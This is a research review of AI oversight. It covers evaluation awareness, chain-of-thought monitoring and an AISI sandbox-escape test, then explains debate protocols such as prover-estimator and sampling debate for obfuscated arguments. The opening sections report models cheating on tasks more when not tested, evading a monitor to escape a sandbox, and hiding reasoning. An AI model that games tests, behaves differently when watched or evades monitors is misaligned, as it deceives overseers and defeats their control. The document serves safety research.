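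A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on by taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

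Suppose a model cheats in 34% of real tasks but only 7% of tests that it recognises. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will measure a cheating rate of

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%,

less than a third of the real rate. But a model that suspected a test just as often during real work would behave the same way in both, and the measurement would be accurate. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in ordinary use, which the 96% figure doesn't show.

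Overseers can also look for signs of cheating in the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. This helps less if the model detects that someone is reading, or can solve the task without writing out its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

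In another AISI test, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest protections, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

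When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour loses more value as evidence than its bad behaviour does, because it may be behaving well because of the test. It might explain bad behaviour by saying it thought nobody real was involved, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing this. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says the situation is simulated.

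## Handling arguments whose error neither side can find

Checking a long argument through debate takes little work if the judge only has to examine one disputed step. Suppose an AI system, the prover, reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and its conclusion depends on 10,000 small judgements, such as whether a particular study has a clear flaw. The prover writes out every step, and a second system, the critic, points to a step it considers wrong. A person checks only that step, and the debater who is right about it wins.

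*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, in a simple model, the judge of a debate needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however many it would take to verify the answer directly. If direct verification would take T judgements, the honest debater does roughly T log T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debaters and the judge can also question fresh copies of either system that have not seen the debate, which makes it harder for a dishonest debater to stay consistent.

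When people disagree about a step, the prover predicts what fraction of them would agree with it. For example, if the prover predicts that three quarters of raters would see a flaw in a study and the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of raters. The prover wins if the result is close enough to three quarters. The judge needs more ratings if small errors in the predictions could change the final conclusion a lot.

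The prover has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) considers an AI system that uses shortcuts learned from its training data. If the system needs n steps and the human-checkable version needs n¹⁰⁰, then a ten-step argument becomes 10¹⁰⁰ steps long, which is too long for anyone to write out.

The debaters could instead expand only the part they disagree about. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, the critic picks one, and the prover splits that one, until a person can judge the subclaim that remains. With 1,000 subclaims at each of three levels, the full argument has a billion pieces, but the debaters write out only 3,000. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018. It relies on the critic being able to tell which subclaim is false.

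### A false claim that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described how debate fails when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that the prover splits a claim into many steps, at least one of them wrong, and neither side can find the wrong one. The problem had come up in practice debates between people, but the simplest example uses factoring.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that 8,633 is prime. If it were not, it would have a divisor no larger than its square root, which is just under 93. The prover therefore splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into seven ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor:

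2–14, 15–27, 28–40, 41–53, 54–66, 67–79, 80–92.

Without finding a divisor, the critic can tell that one of these claims is false. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8,633 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 7,020. This calculation does not show which range contains the divisor.

Here the critic can find 89 by trial division. But if N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, neither debater can feasibly find a divisor. If the prover splits each disputed range into 1,000 parts, the debate takes about 100 rounds to reach a single number. The critic has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of guessing the right part every time. If it guesses wrong even once, the prover has a true claim to defend and wins.

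Whoever chose the two prime factors of N could identify the false claim immediately, because the primes are a trapdoor. But the prover can build this argument without the trapdoor, by taking N from a stranger's public key. It then knows no more about the factors than the critic does, so getting it to reveal everything it knows would not locate the error.

In this example the judge could run the Fermat test and ignore the debate, but other questions may have no such test. The judge also cannot reject every argument of this form, because an honest prover might split a true claim in the same way.

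### Planting a challenge

Brown-Cohen's 2024 post suggests letting the critic test whether the prover can really answer questions of this kind:

1. The critic secretly picks two primes, such as 71 and 83, and multiplies them to get 5,893.
2. It gives 5,893 to a fresh copy of the prover and asks which ranges contain a divisor.
3. If the copy claims that none do, the critic reveals 71 and 83, and the judge multiplies them.

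The critic still does not know which of the original claims is false, but it has shown that the prover will make such claims without knowing whether they are true. The number 5,893 is a planted instance, like the tasks with known answers that a client hides among a contractor's real work.

The method works only if the critic can create a problem together with its solution. As with any planted task, the prover must also be unable to tell the problem from a real one.

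Some problems fail the first requirement. Suppose h is a hash function that turns 2n bits into n bits. Given a random n-bit string x, the question is whether some n-bit string w makes h(x, w) all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w with one hash, but to plant a solution, the critic needs a pair x and w that hashes to all zeros, and finding one takes about 2ⁿ attempts.

Planting becomes easy if we change the question slightly and ask whether, for a given x and y, some w satisfies h(x, w) = y. The critic picks x and w at random, computes y = h(x, w), and hands over x and y. A planted pair always has a solution, while only about 63% of random pairs do, but nobody can feasibly tell planted pairs from random ones without knowing w. This works because the critic can accept whatever output the hash gives.

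No method works for every problem. The critic could pick a possible answer at random and, if it fails the test, reverse the test so that it passes, but this could make an easy problem hard. For example, "find a route of at most 10 kilometres" could become "find a route of more than 10 kilometres". Finding a short route is easy, but finding a long one that never visits the same place twice is as hard as any problem in NP, so an honest prover could fail the challenge.

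The copy might also answer "I don't know", and then the critic would not catch it in a false claim. Many such answers would suggest that the prover was bluffing about N, but only if the planted problems are as hard for the prover as the original. A prover that knew the secret prime factors of N could answer every question about N and still be unable to factor the critic's number. Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to define suitably similar problems and turned to a different protocol.

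### Estimating where the error might be

In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the error. It becomes an estimator, which only says how likely each claim is to be true. The version in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from this probability matches its answer.
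2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer uses these probabilities to draw a random set of answers, and works out what they imply for the claim they support. On average, the prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way.
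5. The prover picks a subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is wrong, and the debate continues from step 2.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses depending on how far off the estimator was.

Suppose the prover claims that N is prime and splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges. The estimator runs the Fermat test and gives the primality claim a probability of 0. It treats exactly one range as containing a divisor, with all 1,000 equally likely, so it gives each claim that a range has no divisor a probability of 99.9%.

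Any range the prover picks almost certainly contains no divisor, so the estimator is off by only 0.1 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into 1,000 parts, the estimator gives each part a 99.9999% chance of containing no divisor. The prover cannot find a large error, so it earns almost nothing.

The estimator has to specify how the claims depend on one another. If it treated them as independent, the chance that all 1,000 were true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. That would contradict its earlier estimate of 0, and the prover would profit.

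The general proof shows that, for any prover, some estimator can give probabilities such that answers drawn from them look the same to the prover, on average, as the real answers. The proof starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever one of the prover's methods can detect a difference between the drawn answers and the real ones. After a limited number of corrections, none of those methods can detect a difference.

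Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each correction requires knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator. The proof's limit on the estimator's size also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so with ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion. The example with 1,000 ranges is manageable only because its probabilities follow a simple pattern.

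The estimator in the proof can also consult the prover's strategy. Without this, a prover that secretly knew a divisor of N could pick the range containing it, where the estimator had assigned a probability of 99.9%, and collect a large reward, profiting even though its original claim was false. The protocol therefore does not protect an estimator from a prover with a trapdoor that the estimator cannot use.

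### True arguments that one error would overturn

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, all correct. The estimator claims that exactly one step is wrong but that it doesn't know which. Its estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong, but its estimate for each step is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the honest prover also earns almost nothing.

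Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its correct answer, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Fragile arguments have a large ρ:

| Argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support the claim, and 66 do | 17 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 |
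| Most of 99 studies support the claim, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| All 1,000 steps are correct | 1 | 1,000 |

If a true argument is stable enough, a lying estimator must make a noticeable error on at least one subclaim. It can keep lying until a person judges the last claim, or move towards the truth earlier and fail a consistency check. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the prover's eventual gain outweighs its earlier losses.

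Whoever runs the debate sets ρ in advance. A larger value allows more fragile arguments but reduces the reward for honesty. With three levels of subclaims, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only one trillionth if ρ is 1,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the protocol needs stability only to accept true arguments. A good estimator can still beat false arguments on average, however unstable they are. The protocol avoids accepting obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects some true arguments that both debaters know how to answer. A possible compromise is to require Lean proofs for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, and use debate for claims supported by many pieces of evidence.

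The original version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026 with all three as authors.

### Sampling instead of estimating

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The critic can either show that an argument is too fragile, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim at random for further debate.

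Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If in fact most do not, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrongly counted. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding an error. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, the critic objects that one mistake would eliminate the majority.

With three levels and ρ set to 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 290 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. Checking the whole argument would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 final claims. The critic needs to know only how the subclaims combine, not which ones are false.

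This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee of the prover-estimator protocol is an average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other side does, which should make training easier. In the prover-estimator protocol, the estimator may need a different strategy for each prover.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the critic and judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. For an argument with 1,000 unrelated steps that must all be correct, the critic and judge need at least 980 questions between them to be right 99% of the time. This is consistent with the result about doubly-efficient debate, where the critic examines the whole argument and only the judge's work is small. A better protocol would have to use some structure in human judgement or make better use of the critic's own ability to solve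 problems.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a second AI system is needed. Debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, which may not be realistic. They give methods for checking a single prover when a small fraction of wrong human answers would not change the conclusion. If the conclusion would hold with 2% of the answers wrong, the judge needs on the order of 50 spot checks. The methods also work when the source of answers has a simple algebraic structure. Like debate, however, they do not handle arbitrary fragile arguments, which remain the main obstacle.

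### Whether training finds honest strategies

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full experiment with prover-estimator debate. They trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate questions about long reading passages. Larger language models judged the final claims.

The training largely failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's behavior barely changed. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

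Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn. Their evidence does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak for the task. The 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 training steps, and all the debates were shallow. The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments. It shows that a theorem about the best strategies does not guarantee that training will find them, but it provides little evidence about whether stronger models could find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI systems should centre on learning.

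Even successful training would leave other problems. If people consistently misjudge some kinds of claim, a prover can learn to steer debates towards those claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters could disclose unwanted information while answering honestly. According to UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, using debate safely requires good human judgements and evidence that training has explored enough possible strategies, as well as a solution to obfuscated arguments. The sketch also relies on continued training after deployment and applies only where individual mistakes do little harm.
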